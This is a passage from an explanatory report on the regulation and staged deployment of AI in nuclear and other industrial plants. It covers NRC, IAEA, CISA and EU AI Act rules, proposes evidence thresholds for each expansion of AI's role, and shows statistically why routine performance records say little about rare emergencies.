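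Emergencies have their own rule. Under paragraph (x) of 50.54, the plant owner may take reasonable action that departs from its licence conditions or technical specifications when the public needs protection immediately and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator, at least, to approve the action first. (At a plant that has shut down permanently, a certified fuel handler may do so instead.)

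AI could suggest such a departure but not authorise it. The law therefore reserves for a person the decisions for which the rules give no adequate answer, which supporters of human judgement care about most. An owner who automates routine work still needs a senior operator who understands the plant well enough to break a rule safely. Software that enforced every technical specification without an override could prevent her from using the power that paragraph (x) gives the plant.

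Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for commercial reactors, allows more automation. Under the version the agency proposed in October 2024, if a plant needed no human action to keep people safe in an accident, its owner could train and qualify operators under a general licence, without the NRC licensing each one. The proposal also allowed a plant to adjust its output automatically to match grid demand if an operator, a control system or a protection system could immediately reject an unsafe request.

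This approach makes the human role depend on the reactor's design. A small reactor that cools itself after shutdown may need less from its operators, whether or not it uses AI. Installing a sophisticated controller in a large pressurised-water reactor would not by itself justify the same reduction in the operators' role.

### Guidance and law outside the NRC

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) covers the same move from development to use in plants. It is part of the agency's Nuclear Energy Series, which is separate from the IAEA safety standards, and it does not bind national regulators. An owner can use it to plan a project but must still satisfy its national regulator.

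In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners in Australia, the UK and other allied countries published advice for a wider range of plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as pumps and power lines. The agencies advise owners to understand the AI's risks, use it only where there is a good reason, govern and test it, and keep people in charge with a safe fallback. They warn against using language models to make safety decisions.

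They also recommend ways of sending plant data out to an AI system without giving outsiders lasting access to the plant's network. This physically separates the advisory steps from the control steps. If data can only flow out, neither a faulty model nor a hacker who takes it over can move a valve. An owner who later wants closed-loop control has to open a path back into the plant, which would be a natural point to require a new safety case.

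The European Union's AI Act classes some AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. A safety component is, broadly, a part that performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. Software that searches old repair orders would rarely qualify, but a learned controller on a gas network might.

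Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design, test for accuracy and make the system keep logs. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The plant owner must assign competent people to oversee the system and normally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

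### What would justify the next step?

These rules set limits, but an owner still has to decide whether to give a system a larger role. A good record at one step is not enough to justify the next, because each step introduces a new way to fail. A monitor that detects every rising vibration may still attribute it to the wrong part, and a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad recommendation. The table suggests what an owner could ask for before each step.

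| Move | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|
| From document search to monitoring | On old plant data, the AI detects known faults earlier than staff did, without too many false alarms |
| From monitoring to diagnosis | It identifies faults that independent testers planted, and answers "unknown" when a fault is unlike its training data |
| From diagnosis to recommended action | In a silent trial, its proposals match crews' own decisions or experts judge them better |
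| From recommended action to action with consent | Crews reject planted bad advice in a simulator, and can reverse every permitted action in time |
| From action with consent to supervised closed-loop control | A separate system keeps the plant safe even if the AI takes the worst action open to it |

Agreement between the AI and operators is easy to log but also easy to misread. Suppose a log covers 10,000 decisions and operators needed to act in only 100 of them. A system that never recommended action would agree with the operators 99% of the time. The owner should count those 100 cases separately and have experts review each disagreement, because sometimes the AI will have been right. The operators must also decide before they see the AI's answer, or their agreement may only show that they followed it.

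Planted faults, like the one in the PRO-AID trial, give a clearer result because the testers know the answer. An owner can introduce such faults safely by altering a copy of the plant's data, so that no real controller receives the false reading. The choice of faults matters as much as the number. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) includes a test on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use. The language model must choose between normal operation and five named faults. This makes scoring simple and lets researchers compare methods fairly, but a test for plant use would need unlisted faults and runs with more than one fault.

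Whether an action is reversible depends on time as well as equipment. If a bad valve setting would trip the plant in 20 minutes, and the crew needs three minutes to notice, two to take over and five to steady the process, they have ten minutes to spare. If the trip would come in eight minutes, the crew could not recover in time, even though the valve can move back at any point. Some actions cannot be undone on this timescale, such as pumping seawater into a reactor, which would probably end its working life. An owner could allow AI to switch between two feedwater pumps long before considering letting it make a decision like that.

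Protection systems have to stay independent of the AI as its role grows. If the model that monitors a pump also controls it, one error could affect both monitoring and control. Before giving the model control, the owner would need another way to detect faults, preferably with different instruments and simpler logic.

### Why years of good routine advice say little about rare events

Suppose an advisory system makes 20 recommendations a day for five years, and all 36,500 are good. If the recommendations are independent, this is strong evidence that, under the conditions of those five years, the system gives bad advice less than once in about 12,000 recommendations. Operators would have good reason to trust it with routine work.

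Suppose a serious and unusual transient happens at the plant once every ten years on average. There is a 61% chance that none happened in the five years. If none did, the record doesn't show how good the AI's advice is during such a transient, when it matters most.

More routine experience cannot make up for this. Imagine two systems that are equally good at routine advice, but one fails in 1% of unusual transients and the other in 50%. Let R be the record of 36,500 good recommendations. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the plant has the better system:

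odds after R = odds before R × P(R | better system) / P(R | worse system)

Both systems are equally likely to produce the record, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The owner so far knows no more than on the day of installation about which system the plant has.

Sharing experience between plants helps somewhat. If all 94 US reactors used the same system for five years, they could expect about 47 unusual transients. Good advice in all 47 would rule out a failure rate above about 6%, with 95% confidence. But if the transients fell evenly into ten different kinds, there would be only about five of each, and five successes would rule out only a failure rate above about 45% for that kind. The operators might also have retrained the system several times during those five years.

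A good routine record shows that the instruments, software and network connections work, and that the crew can use the system. A system that performed badly on ordinary days would be a poor candidate for emergencies. But evidence about rare events has to come mainly from simulators, planted faults and independent protection, because too few of them happen at the plant.

### Expanding without the evidence

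To cut costs, owners may expand AI's role before they have this evidence. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technology Deployment Plan for Emerging Technologies in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) notes that many in the industry expect substantial savings from replacing manual monitoring of important systems. Argonne National Laboratory says automated monitoring "facilitates staff reduction" by ending equipment rounds and moving monitoring to a remote centre. Vilim, who helped develop PRO-AID, said in the 2025 press report that if a machine takes over some lower-level tasks, "when someone retires, you don't need to replace him or her".

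Suppliers also present AI as a remedy for staff shortages. Lauderdale told Axios (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026) that the industry could not reach its goals without generative AI, and that the aim was to help workers do more, never to replace them. Both motives are understandable, and a plant that cannot recruit enough engineers may be safer with a good diagnostic tool than without one.

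Staffing cuts are harder to reverse than software changes. An owner can switch off a monitor in a moment, but the loss of field operators may be almost permanent because their replacements need years to learn the plant. If the operators' rounds have ended, nobody may notice a hot smell or damp patch that no sensor detects, and nobody will be practised at opening a stiff steam valve. Owners could keep the rounds for a few years after installing the monitor and record what each finds that the other misses.

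Habit can expand AI's role without any formal decision. Suppose operators approve 99.8% of a system's recommendations. The advice may be excellent, or the operators may have stopped checking it. A manager looking at the approval rate could reasonably conclude that the approval step adds nothing and propose removing it. Giving operators some deliberately bad advice in a simulator could show whether they are still checking.

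Time pressure also pushes advisory systems towards control. Google moved from recommendations to control partly because the recommendations took too much of its operators' time. If a refinery crew has eight minutes' warning and needs six to check the evidence, it has two left to act. Someone will suggest letting the system act first, which might be right for a small, reversible adjustment with separate protection behind it. For anything larger, the owner could look for an earlier warning, or add a simple automatic action with fixed limits, before giving the decision to a model that hasn't been tested on that event.
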